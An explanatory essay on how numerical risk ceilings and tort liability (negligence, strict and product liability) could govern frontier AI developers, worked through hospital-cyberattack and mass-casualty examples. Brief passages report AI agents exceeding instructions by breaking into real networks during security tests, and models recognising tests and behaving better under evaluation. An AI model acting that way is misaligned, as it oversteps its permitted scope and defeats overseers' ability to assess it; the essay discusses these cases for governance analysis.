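# Quantitative risk limits and liability rules for advanced AI

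## What risk limits and liability rules are meant to do

Risk limits and liability rules are two proposed ways of governing frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A risk limit caps the probability of a harm of a given size over a given period, and the developer has to show that its system stays below the cap. A liability rule determines who pays once a system has caused harm. Regulators already set numerical limits of this kind for nuclear plants and aircraft. Liability law is far older, and some of it applies to AI companies without any new statute. Both tools address the problem that a developer collects the gains from building and releasing a model, while people who have never dealt with the developer carry part of the risk.

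### A cost that falls on strangers

Economists call a cost of this sort a negative externality. The usual example is a factory whose owner pays for coal and wages but not for the damage that the smoke does to the neighbours. The factory therefore puts out more smoke than it would if the owner had to pay for that damage.

An AI example is a model that is very good at finding security holes in software. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the law professor Ramakrishnan, cites an April 2026 announcement by Anthropic, a frontier developer, that one of its models had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser. A hospital's technicians can use such a model to find and close the holes in the hospital network. A criminal gang can use it to break in, lock the patient records and demand a ransom. If the gang succeeds,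 the hospital loses money and its patients may be seriously harmed, even if none of them ever bought anything from the developer.

Some fictional figures help here. They cover one year and the hospitals of one region.

| | Chance of a short outage (cost: $5 million) | Chance of a long shutdown (cost: $300 million) | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 8% | 0.5% | $1.90 million |
| Release without safeguards | 10% | 1% | $3.50 million |
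| Release with safeguards | 8.4% | 0.6% | $2.22 million |

Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's probability multiplied by its size. With no release, that is 8% of $5 million plus 0.5% of $300 million.

Now suppose the safeguards, such as a filter that blocks requests for attack code and staff who watch for suspicious accounts, cost the developer $500,000 a year. They cut expected harm by $1.28 million, so the hospitals and the developer together are better off with them. But if the hospitals bear the losses, the developer spends $500,000 and gets nothing back, so it may leave the safeguards out without being malicious or stupid.

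Competition makes the problem worse. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, a developer that delays a model for extra testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, and companies have less reason to spend on safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. One anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gathered the views of 272 experts, argued from an extreme case in which a developer might earn trillions of dollars from AI powerful enough to automate the economy, but no court would be left to hold it liable if that AI escaped control and killed everyone. The economist Guerreiro reaches a milder version of this conclusion with a formal model, in which unregulated developers are unlikely to reduce the risk as far as would be best for society.

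The textbook remedy is a tax equal to the damage. Guerreiro finds this hard to apply to AI because limited liability caps what a company can lose, and because developers may disagree with everyone else about how likely the harm is. This disagreement also matters for risk limits and liability rules, since applying them requires choosing whose estimate to use.

AI models can also benefit people who pay the developer nothing, such as patients when a model helps technicians close a security hole. Ramakrishnan argues that a general-purpose technology is especially likely to produce benefits that its maker cannot charge for, so a rule that makes the developer pay for all the costs its technology imposes on others may discourage it from offering useful abilities at all. The externality argument is therefore a good reason to expect developers left to themselves to spend too little on safety, but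 it does not establish how much caution would be right.

### Putting a size on the risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses "risk" as engineers do, to mean the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. A 1% yearly chance of a $300 million shutdown is a risk in this sense. In everyday speech, the word often means just a bad thing that might happen, such as a cyberattack on a hospital.

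Expected harm combines likelihood and severity into one number, which is convenient but hides how likely and how severe the harm is. A one-in-a-million chance of a $3.5 trillion disaster has the same expected harm as releasing the hospital model without safeguards, but few people would treat the two as equivalent. This is a reason to set separate limits for harms of different sizes. Koessler and her co-authors note that this is the more common practice among regulators, at least for deaths.

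Marginal risk is the risk a model adds compared with a chosen baseline. If the baseline is a world without the hospital model, releasing it without safeguards adds $1.6 million of expected harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that policymakers base their reasoning on marginal risk and ask whether AI models create dangers beyond those society already accepts from older tools such as search engines. That seems sensible, but the result depends heavily on the baseline. If a rival has already released an equally capable model, the next release adds almost no risk, and neither does the one after it. Each developer could therefore pass a test based on marginal risk while the total risk rose.

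Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. In the hospital case, it is $2.22 million of expected harm, of which the model accounts for $320,000. The European Union's AI Act requires the residual risk of systems it classes as high-risk to be acceptable, but it doesn't set a numerical threshold.

### Acting before the harm

A risk limit applies before release, and the question is whether the probability is low enough. Koessler and her co-authors offer a template: the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. For the hospitals, the limit might be that no release may raise the yearly chance of a long shutdown by more than 0.2 percentage points. Without safeguards the model raises it by 0.5 points and fails. With them it raises it by 0.1 and passes. A developer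 that fails can add protections, estimate the risk again and come back. (Lawmakers have mostly had larger events in mind: California's statute on frontier models speaks of catastrophe only above 50 people killed or seriously injured, or one billion dollars of damage.)

The arithmetic is easy once someone has supplied the percentages, but nobody can get them from a record of past releases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that computer scientists cannot yet give the firm numerical assurances about an AI system's behaviour that older safety-critical industries often have to provide.

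Developers have therefore mostly used capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability in a model that trigger extra safeguards. For example, a developer might decide that only vetted customers will get any model that can break into a practice copy of a hospital network without human help. Ability is easier to test than risk, but it is only a rough guide to risk, because the danger to hospitals also depends on how many gangs want to attack them and how well the hospitals are defended. Koessler and her co-authors recommended in 2024 that companies use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the thresholds until risk estimates improve.

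### Acting after the harm

A liability rule determines who pays after something has gone wrong. Most of the relevant law is tort law. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured party can sue for damages, as the hospital might sue the developer for the cost of its shutdown. What the hospital would have to prove depends on the type of liability.

Under negligence, the defendant is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. The developer would pay if it had left out a filter that any careful company would have included. The duty doesn't depend on a contract. According to an article in Lawfare, a legal publication, a company owes this duty to "everyone foreseeably put at risk by its activities", which would include a hospital that was never a customer.

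Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the shutdown even if it had done everything a careful company could do. In *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), the legal scholar Weil gives the standard examples: people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger must compensate anyone they injure, however careful they were.

Product liability holds makers and sellers responsible for harm caused by a defective product. The hospital would claim that the model itself was defective, perhaps because the filter failed whenever a user reworded a request.

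Ramakrishnan writes that ordinary negligence is the only one of these that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law. State courts have not yet settled whether software counts as a product.

Weil criticizes negligence law because courts ask narrow questions. After a car crash, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth making in such a large vehicle. Similarly, a developer could run all the customary tests, release a model that its own engineers suspect is easy to abuse, and owe nothing, because the court would not examine the decision to release it. Strict liability would make the developer pay for the consequences of that decision too.

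Scholars such as Weil mainly hope that liability will lead developers to take precautions before any harm occurs. If a developer expects to pay for every outage and shutdown its model causes, its expected bill is $1.6 million a year without safeguards and $320,000 with them. The safeguards cost $500,000, well below the $1.28 million reduction in the expected bill, so the developer has a selfish reason to install them. The developer, which knows the model better than any regulator does, works out which precautions are worth buying, and no official has to approve a probability in advance.

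That only works if the developer actually has to pay. Someone has to trace the attack to the model, which is hard when a developer, an application builder, a deployer (the business that puts the model to use) and a user all contributed. The victim has to sue and win. The developer must also have enough money left to pay, which Weil and Ramakrishnan agree it would not after a large enough disaster. A risk limit doesn't depend on the developer's ability to pay for enormous harms, because it applies before they occur, but it is only as good as the risk estimate behind it. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability cannot be the main instrument for the gravest dangers, and that governments also need powers to act beforehand.

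### Misuse, accidents and models that exceed their instructions

The hospital could be harmed even if no gang were involved. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, classifies the ways AI can cause harm partly by who, if anyone, intended it.

The gang is a case of misuse, in which a user deliberately directs the model to do harm against the developer's wishes. To estimate the risk, an analyst has to guess how many criminals there are and how skilled they are, as well as what the model can do. Liability is also harder to assign, because the main wrongdoer is the user, who is probably out of the law's reach. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to hack into a cryptocurrency wallet and empty it. Few people would want the developer to be liable for the theft merely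 because its model taught well. The case for liability is stronger if a model wrote the intrusion code for a hospital attack on request, and a rule for misuse has to set the threshold for liability somewhere between these two cases.

In an accident, nobody intends harm. Suppose the hospital has the model maintain its network, and the model installs an update that takes the patient records offline, though nothing indicated that it would. Shah and colleagues call such cases mistakes and expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual roll-out, to handle them fairly well. They think mistakes are much less likely than misuse to cause severe harm. Here the hospital is itself the deployer, and a court might find that it should have kept a backup.

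The remaining case is a model that acts outside its instructions. For example, a developer tells it to look for security holes in a practice network, and it breaks into a real hospital's network because something there would help it finish the task. Shah and colleagues use the term "misalignment" for harm that a system causes knowingly, in a very broad sense of the word, and against its developer's intent. A real case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. Risk limits are harder to apply to misalignment because models can increasingly tell tests from real use and may behave better in tests. Product liability also leaves a gap because, as Ramakrishnan points out, it does not cover a model that a company has used only in-house and never sold, although negligence law does.

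An incident can involve more than one of these types, and some harms fit none of them. Weil gives the example of AI-generated misinformation that spreads during an election, where no particular person would be entitled to sue.

### What kind of evidence there is

No AI catastrophe has occurred, so no one can compute a frequency the way an insurer does for house fires. Fraud and other crime with AI are already common enough to study, but Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, find that the conditions that could set off a catastrophe remain poorly understood. Bommasani and colleagues remark that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm, and they count modelling, simulation and historical comparison as proper evidence. Each kind of evidence has limits, however. Economic theory shows how a developer would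 respond to a rule if the developer reasoned as the theory assumes. Tests count actual failures, but only in the situations that testers thought to try, and they may miss very rare failures. Experts can give a numerical estimate for an event that no test covers, but no one can yet check whether the estimate is right. Nuclear power, aviation, medicine and manufacturing have decades of records, but those records are not about AI. Company documents record what developers promise, and surveys record what the public says it would accept, but either group may act differently. The early lawsuits mostly concern harm to individual chatbot users, which is much smaller in scale than an outage across a region's hospitals.

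## How a numerical limit on AI risk could be derived

Deriving a numerical limit means turning a judgement about how much danger society will tolerate into a rule that engineers can check before a release. This takes four steps: choosing the harm and its unit, setting a ceiling, dividing the ceiling among everything that could cause the harm, and translating each share into a level of AI ability and the safeguards that go with it. Public argument is mostly about the ceiling, but the later steps can easily make the rule a hundred times stricter or looser.

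### From a ceiling to one model's share

The limit can be expressed in terms of deaths, money or a described event. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) prefer a probability and a size, such as a maximum yearly chance of a given amount of economic damage. (Most of them work at SaferAI, which rates how well developers manage risk.) If the size of the harm can't be estimated, they would accept a description. Their example is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. But "damage" could mean a pump that stops for an hour or a city without water for a month. Deaths are easier to count, so the example here uses them.

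The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a regulator decides that the chance of an AI-caused event with more than 1,000 deaths must stay below 1 in 10,000 a year. This is a plausible figure, since one British limit for accidents that kill 1,000 people, listed by Koessler and colleagues, is at the same level. Ten models are in use, and the regulator gives each an equal share, which is 1 in 100,000 a year. One developer estimates that its new model would add a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year if released without safeguards. That is 100 times the model's share, so the safeguards have to remove 99% of the risk.

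In general, the required fractional cut in a model's risk is one minus the ratio of its share of the ceiling to its risk without safeguards. The cut depends on how many models will share the ceiling and how dangerous each would be without safeguards, and nobody knows either number well.

| Models sharing the ceiling | Share of each, per year | Required cut if the model alone adds 1 in 1,000 | Required cut if it adds 1 in 100 |
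|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 99% |
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 99.99% |

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends a margin of safety to cover this sort of uncertainty. A developer whose best guess is 1 in 1,000, but who cannot rule out 1 in 100, would then plan to cut the risk by 99.9%.

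Equal shares are the simplest way to divide the ceiling, but the shares can also be unequal. Campos and colleagues compare the ceiling to a budget. A developer that mainly wants to improve its model's coding could allocate more of the budget to cyberattack risk and less to other dangers. In the example, the developer might assign 50% of its 1 in 100,000 to biological weapons, 30% to cyberattacks and 20% to the model escaping control. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) instead divides a system's budget among its data, its hardware and the model itself. It checks only the total, so one component may exceed its share if another uses less than its own.

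However the regulator divides the ceiling, a limit with a narrower scope must be lower. Koessler and colleagues cite American rules for rocket launches, where limits of 30 in a million for each of three hazards add up to roughly 1 in 10,000 for the whole launch.

Adding up shares in this way assumes that the risks are separate, but Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that their three components are not causally independent. The risks from different models can also overlap or interact. If a terrorist group could get identical help from any of the ten models, the regulator would count one attack ten times and overstate the danger. The sum would understate the danger if the group combined two models that are each fairly harmless alone.

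### Pairing abilities with safeguards

A developer still can't easily apply a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year, because testers can't observe the yearly probability of an epidemic. They can, however, find out within weeks whether a model answers difficult laboratory questions correctly. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use the limit to help set capability thresholds, and use those thresholds to guide most release decisions for now.

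An analyst needs a risk model to connect the two. A risk model describes how the harm would come about and gives a probability for each step. Suppose two groups a year would seriously attempt an attack that kills more than 1,000 people, and the AI model's whole share goes to this danger. An AI model that can guide a beginner through the work raises each group's chance of success by 1 in 2,000. This adds a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, so the model needs safeguards that remove 99% of the added risk. A weaker model, useful only to trained scientists, raises each group's chance by 1 in 20,000. This adds 1 in 10,000 a year, so the model needs a 90% cut. A model that can only repeat textbooks raises each group's chance by 1 in 400,000. This adds 1 in 200,000 a year, which is within the model's share, so it needs no special safeguards.

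To follow the resulting rule, the developer tests whether the model can help a beginner, a scientist or neither, and looks up the safeguards required for that result.

Campos and colleagues propose this pairing, calling the measure of ability a key risk indicator and the measure of protection a key control indicator. In their fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, must have a specified level of protection against theft so that the yearly chance of $500 million in damage stays below 1%. To choose the test, they would ask security experts which tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal gang's odds of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points, and then test models on those tasks. They concede that such links between ability and risk are still hard to establish.

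Once a regulator sets any two of the risk ceiling, the model's ability and the safeguards, the third follows. Campos and colleagues expect that developers will have to limit ability, because they have few good safeguards against the worst harms. If the best available protections remove only 90% of the risk, the developer in the example may release the model that helps scientists but not the one that helps beginners. A developer that cannot meet the safeguard target must halt development until it can.

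A filter that blocks 99% of dangerous requests reduces the risk by less than 99%, because an attacker can reword the request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The control indicator for safeguards therefore has to measure what a persistent attacker can achieve.

Pairs also go out of date when conditions outside the model change. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, criticize companies' capability thresholds for neglecting such conditions, including the number and strength of attackers. If four groups a year were trying instead of two, the model that helps beginners would add a risk of 1 in 500 and need a 99.5% cut, even though the model itself had not changed. Campos and colleagues propose that developers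 also track some outside signals, such as criminals' growing use of language models.

Analysts do not agree on how to build the risk model. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, compares two approaches. One follows particular attacks step by step, much as above. The other links attackers, defences and model abilities in a network of conditional probabilities and computes the chance that the threat as a whole crosses a limit. A standard network cannot directly represent feedback, such as attackers and defenders who keep adapting to each other, and the number of probabilities it needs can grow exponentially as analysts add detail. Experts have to estimate many of those probabilities from little data. The paper adds that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, usually without justification. The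 inputs may be related, because an AI model that makes an attack more likely to succeed may also attract more attackers.

### Why extreme harms need their own ceilings

The example limits a probability, but a regulator could instead limit expected harm, which Banerjee and Raju write as R = Σ L(ω)p(ω), where L(ω) is the loss from an outcome ω and p(ω) is its probability. The two kinds of limit give similar answers for moderate harms but very different ones for the largest harms.

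With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million annual chance of human extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year. It still falls within the example's limit of 1 in 10,000, using only one hundredth of it. An event right at that limit that kills just over 1,000 people amounts to about 0.1 expected deaths a year, 80,000 times fewer than the extinction risk.

People who worry most about extinction tend to reason in expected deaths. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, notes that cutting the probability by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation, which seems well worth some mathematicians' time. Expected harm is an awkward basis for a legal limit, though, because it depends on a guess about the probability of extinction. An analyst who lowers the annual estimate from one in a million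 to one in ten million removes 7,200 expected deaths a year. No test could show which figure is right, so whoever supplies the guess effectively decides whether the model passes.

Separate ceilings for harms of different sizes avoid much of this problem, but someone has to decide how steeply the ceilings should fall as the number of deaths rises. Holding expected deaths at 0.1 a year would require a ceiling of 1 in 10 million for an event with a million deaths and 1 in 80 billion for extinction. Koessler and colleagues describe a stricter Dutch rule for large accidents, under which the permitted probability falls with the square of the number of deaths. Starting from the example's 1 in 10,000 for 1,000 deaths, that rule would give 1 in 10 billion for a million deaths. The choice between the two rules depends on whether one disaster with 10,000 deaths is worse than ten disasters with 1,000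 deaths each, as Dutch regulators evidently think it is.

### The ceilings proposed for AI

The most prominent number comes from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. In pre-trial testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI in December 2025, Russell said humanity would accept an extinction risk of about 1 in 100 million a year as reasonable (quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*). He argued that the risk from AI should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids and similar hazards. He gave the journalist Whitworth (2025) a range of 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, arguing that if society accepts a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown, the acceptable chance of extinction must be lower still.

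The nuclear argument is the weaker of the two. Accounts of its starting point differ. In *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, the columnist Koch reports that Russell accepts a 1 in a million chance of a meltdown, rather than 1 in 10 million, with the same 1 in 100 million for extinction. The step from meltdown to extinction is also hard to defend. Russell reduces the probability by a factor of 10 to 100, but extinction would kill 80,000 times as many people as even a meltdown with 100,000 deaths. Judged by expected deaths, his ceiling is lenient, since a 1 in 100 million chance of extinction equals 80 expected deaths a year.

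The asteroid comparison at least gives a reason for one particular number. But people tolerate the risk from asteroids because they have had little choice, and this does not mean they agree to a new risk of equal size that a company creates for profit.

Neither weakness much affects Russell's practical conclusion. He told Whitworth that present systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, and both ends of that range imply an extinction risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year. The heads of AI companies have given estimates of 10% to 25%, and a senior researcher at Anthropic said more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. These estimates have no stated time period, but 10% spread evenly over two decades is 0.5% a year, which would exceed even a ceiling a thousand times looser than Russell's 1 in 100 million. So if the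 estimates are anywhere near right, the exact ceiling hardly matters. They may be wrong, though, and Russell testified that he could not say where they come from.

Russell would make developers prove that they meet the limit. In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), he described the industry's usual complaint that nobody can make high-confidence statements about the safety of these systems, so a rule requiring them would hand the lead to China. He replied that the companies are responsible for this problem because they chose a technology that doesn't allow such statements. He compared them to an imaginary aviation industry that breeds enormous birds instead of building aeroplanes, then lobbies against the regulator for refusing to certify birds that eat their passengers.

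That is a fair point about who should carry the burden. It also means that Russell's ceiling, if a government enforced it today, would effectively ban the most capable models until someone found a way to prove them safe. He would probably accept this, since he signed a public letter in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until it can be done safely.

Other published numbers are mostly illustrative. Campos and colleagues offer limits of 10% for infrastructure damage and 1% for $500 million in damage to show what a limit would look like, and do not defend either as the right level. Banerjee and Raju leave the budgets as symbols, without assigning them values. California's statute on frontier models defines how large a catastrophe must be but sets no maximum probability. For harms between a bad cyberattack and the end of humanity, including the example's 1,000 deaths,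 a regulator would have to borrow a limit from another industry or derive a new one.

### Objections to setting a number

Nobody has obvious authority to choose the ceiling. Campos and colleagues propose that regulators set it through democratic procedures, as in aviation, and Koessler and colleagues agree that regulators should ultimately decide. Governments have been slow to do so. Raman and colleagues report that 27 countries and the European Union announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 that they intended to define thresholds for intolerable risk. More than two years later, Jackson and colleagues found that existing thresholds were still largely qualitative or based on capabilities.

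A strong argument for stating a numerical limit is that companies choose one anyway. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a post by SaferAI, describes a typical conversation in which one person thinks a certain level of ability is too dangerous even with the planned safeguards, because it could lead to more than a million deaths. Another puts the chance of that at 5% and finds 5% acceptable. They disagree about acceptable risk rather than capability thresholds, and more testing would not settle the matter. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' safety documents, likewise treats each capability threshold as an implicit risk tolerance, and asks companies to publish the maximum risk they would accept in each domain. Stating the number does little to make it legitimate, however, because a limit on extinction risk chosen in Washington or Brussels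 also applies to the lives of people in Lagos who had no say in it.

A ceiling can also block a model that does more good than harm. The model in the example adds a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of an event that kills just over 1,000 people, or about one expected death a year. If it also helped doctors save 5,000 lives a year, refusing to release it would look perverse.

But a developer can usually release the model with safeguards instead of withholding it. If those safeguards remove 99% of the danger and leave the medical uses intact, very few lives are lost because of the limit. The objection is strong only when no such safeguards exist. Even then, a regulator can account for benefits when setting the limit. Russell does this himself in Koch's account, where society tolerates some risk of a meltdown because the benefit of nuclear power is clear. A full cost-benefit analysis of every release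 would be more flexible, but Ziosi and colleagues consider the method poorly suited to decisions with high uncertainty and harms that are hard to measure.

Limits on marginal risk can let the total rise even if every developer complies. Suppose the rule lets each new model add 1 in 100,000 to the yearly risk, compared with the models already on the market. After twenty releases that each add this much, the total is 1 in 5,000, twice the ceiling. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. They find that developers differ in whether they compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. Koessler and colleagues warn that if a company can count its competitors' expected systems in the baseline, it could behave recklessly on the grounds that its competitors will too. They also want increases in risk stated in absolute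 terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks.

The remedy is to fix the baseline at a date before capable models existed and cap the total increase in risk since then. Jackson and colleagues point out that as criminals come to use AI routinely, analysts will find it harder to estimate how often attacks would succeed without it. The errors in a fixed baseline may therefore be large, but it is still better than a moving one, which would allow each new release to add a further increase in risk.

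Even a perfect rule binds only the developers it covers. If nine of the ten models in the example stay within 1 in 100,000 and the tenth is released without safeguards at 1 in 1,000, the total is about eleven times the ceiling. A reader commenting on SaferAI's post objects that if the leading companies behave well but open-source models catch up a few years later, the same harms are only delayed. In his talk, Russell proposes addressing this with computer chips that run only software with a proof of safety. No government has anything like that in place, and it would not help with chips already in use. For now, a limit on one company is best understood as a limit on that company's contribution to the world's risk, not on the total. It can still be worth having, particularly if that company's model is the most dangerous one available.

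A published limit gives developers an incentive to manipulate their risk estimates. If the limit is 1 in 100,000, a company that estimates its risk at 1 in 50,000 can revise its assumptions until it gets a passing result, which is easy in a risk model with dozens of uncertain inputs. SaferAI suspects in its post that competition already pushes companies towards low estimates. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe also worried about the tests, because developers can tune a model to a known benchmark or leave bad results out of their reports, and a model may recognize that it is being tested.

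Vague limits do not prevent these problems either, and they leave outsiders with less to check. SaferAI's post cites nuclear power, where early risk estimates were poor but engineers had to publish their methods, and critics then improved them. Independent evaluators and a margin of safety would make gaming harder. So would following the advice to let capability thresholds guide the release decision, since an outsider with access to the model can rerun a capability test but has no similar way to check a company's guess about how many terrorists there are.

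## How liability is supposed to make developers careful

The economic case for liability starts from a simple model of accidents. An injurer chooses how much to spend on precautions and how much of a risky activity to carry out. A victim bears the losses unless a court makes the injurer pay. In the simplest version, both sides know the probabilities, courts make no mistakes, every victim sues, and the injurer can always pay. The best outcome leaves the most benefit after subtracting the costs of precautions and accidents, whoever bears them. AI fits these assumptions badly, but the model helps show what goes wrong when each one fails.

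### When a precaution is worth its cost

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), an American appeals court had to decide whether a barge's owner should have kept an attendant aboard. The barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while the attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the answer depended on the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if B < PL.

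Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so economists compare a precaution's cost with the reduction in expected harm. Under this version of the Hand formula, a precaution is required when B < (P₀ − P₁)L, where B is its cost, P₀ and P₁ are the probabilities of harm without and with it, and L is the size of the harm.

Suppose a developer can spend $2 million a year on monitoring that cuts the annual chance of a $500 million cyberattack from 2% to 1%. Expected harm falls from $10 million to $5 million a year. This $5 million reduction is larger than the $2 million cost, so a developer that leaves out the monitoring is negligent. Suppose also that the deployment earns $5 million a year before paying for monitoring and $3 million after. The table gives average yearly results in millions of dollars.

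| Developer's choice | Profit with no liability | Profit under negligence | Profit under strict liability | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy without monitoring | 5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Deploy with monitoring | 3 | 3 | −2 | −2 |
| Do not deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no liability, the developer skips the monitoring and keeps $5 million. Under negligence, a developer that skips it is liable for the full $10 million of expected harm, while one that installs it is not liable. Under strict liability, the developer pays for attacks whether or not it installs the monitoring, but spending $2 million on monitoring reduces the expected damages by $5 million. A developer that deploys will therefore install the monitoring under either liability rule.

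### Whether to deploy at all

The two rules differ in who bears the $5 million of expected harm that remains. Under negligence, the victims bear it, because the developer has done everything the law requires. The developer goes ahead with the deployment and earns $3 million, although society loses $2 million. Under strict liability, the developer would lose that $2 million, so it calls off the deployment.

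The economist Shavell proved a general version of this result in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). His example, like Weil's, is a car trip. Under negligence, a careful driver has no reason to consider the danger to pedestrians when he decides whether to go out. For businesses, the effect works through prices. Careful taxi drivers owe nothing for accidents under negligence, so their fares leave out the cost of those accidents and people take too many taxis. Similarly, a subscription to an AI model would be too cheap if its price left out the cost of the attacks the model makes possible.

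The choice between strict liability and negligence matters less when the victims are customers. In Shavell's model, customers who know the risk count it as part of the price, so under a negligence rule they buy the right amount. A hospital buying an AI model to run its network could choose a safer one, if it could tell which was safer. It has no such choice when a criminal uses his own subscription to attack it, so the case for strict liability is strongest for harm to strangers.

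Victims can also affect the risk. A hospital, for example, can keep backups and limit how many of its machines it connects to the internet. If the developer is strictly liable except where the hospital was careless, the hospital will keep backups but has no reason to limit the connections, because it is compensated for any losses that remain. Under negligence, the hospital bears the losses that remain when the developer is careful, so it will do both, but the developer then has no reason to limit its deployments. Shavell proved that no rule based only on the parties' care and the harm done leads both sides to the right level of activity. For large attacks, the developer's decisions probably matter more than the hospital's.

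Negligence might restrain activity more than the economic model implies. In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that negligence law "has no purchase" when an AI model misbehaves in a way that no known precaution could have prevented. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find that releasing the model was itself careless. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania decision under which a company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is "too harmful to be used by anyone". He also found no lawsuit in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

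If a jury accepted this reasoning in the example, the developer would owe the remaining $5 million under negligence too, and the two rules would have the same effect. But a drug that nobody should take is an extreme case. The deployment in the example is profitable and costs society only $2 million a year on balance, and a jury would have to work out that figure from a 1% probability that nobody can observe. Negligence law can probably apply to a reckless release, but it is much less likely to stop a release whose expected harm only modestly exceeds its benefits.

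### When courts cannot judge what care was due

The model assumes that a court can calculate the Hand formula. Suppose instead that the court excuses the developer for leaving out the monitoring because it was not yet customary. Developers who expect such rulings will skip the monitoring to save $2 million, and victims will bear $10 million of expected harm instead of $5 million.

Mistakes like this are plausible for frontier AI. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung note in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that judges and juries may lack the technical knowledge to decide whether a developer took reasonable care. Courts usually rely on industry standards and expert witnesses for this, but many leading experts have close professional and social ties to the developers. Weil reports in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) that the legal scholar Kevin Frazier thinks the norms of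 AI are still too new for existing tort law to be a sound basis.

Courts have some ways around the problem. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not merely by what is common. A developer therefore has no automatic defence when its whole industry is careless, and a voluntary standard such as the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency, may already influence a verdict. Dickinson (2026) is more confident still, arguing in *Law Proofing the Future* that general rules such as those of tort have coped with one new technology after another, while statutes written for a particular technology set the rules before anyone understands the issues it raises.

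Ramakrishnan adds that a court need not understand how a neural network works internally. In cases about car design, courts look at the manufacturer's policies, its decision to release the car and the overall death rate, and they could do the same for AI. He would also make it easier to get a case to a jury. If a model has plainly malfunctioned, for instance by encouraging a user to commit suicide, the jury could find the developer negligent without expert evidence about exactly what the developer did wrong. A bolder version would require the developer to prove it was careful.

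Under strict liability, a court doesn't have to decide whether the developer took reasonable care. Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that this makes strict liability easier to apply than negligence, and that it also rewards precautions courts don't yet know about. Suppose $1 million of research would produce a new safeguard that cuts the remaining risk in the example from 1% to 0.5%. Expected harm would fall by $2.5 million, so a strictly liable developer has a reason to pay for the research. Negligence gives no such reason to a developer that already meets the accepted standard, because a court won't blame it for failing to use a safeguard that doesn't exist.

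Van der Merwe and colleagues say that negligence liability can also push companies beyond what regulation requires, if the rest of the industry follows stricter practices. Weil is therefore wrong to write that his opponents acknowledge this advantage as belonging to strict liability alone. But negligence only helps in this way with practices that someone has already adopted, so Weil's point about new safeguards holds. That point is important because nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe.

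### When harm is hard to trace

Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a criminal who uses AI to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. Suppose victims trace the harm and win in only one case out of three. Under strict liability, the monitoring in the example now reduces the developer's expected bill from $3.3 million to $1.7 million. That saving is less than the $2 million cost of monitoring, so the developer does better by deploying without monitoring, and makes a profit by doing so.

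In theory, negligence works better here. A developer that installs the monitoring avoids all $3.3 million of its expected liability, so the monitoring is still worth its $2 million cost.

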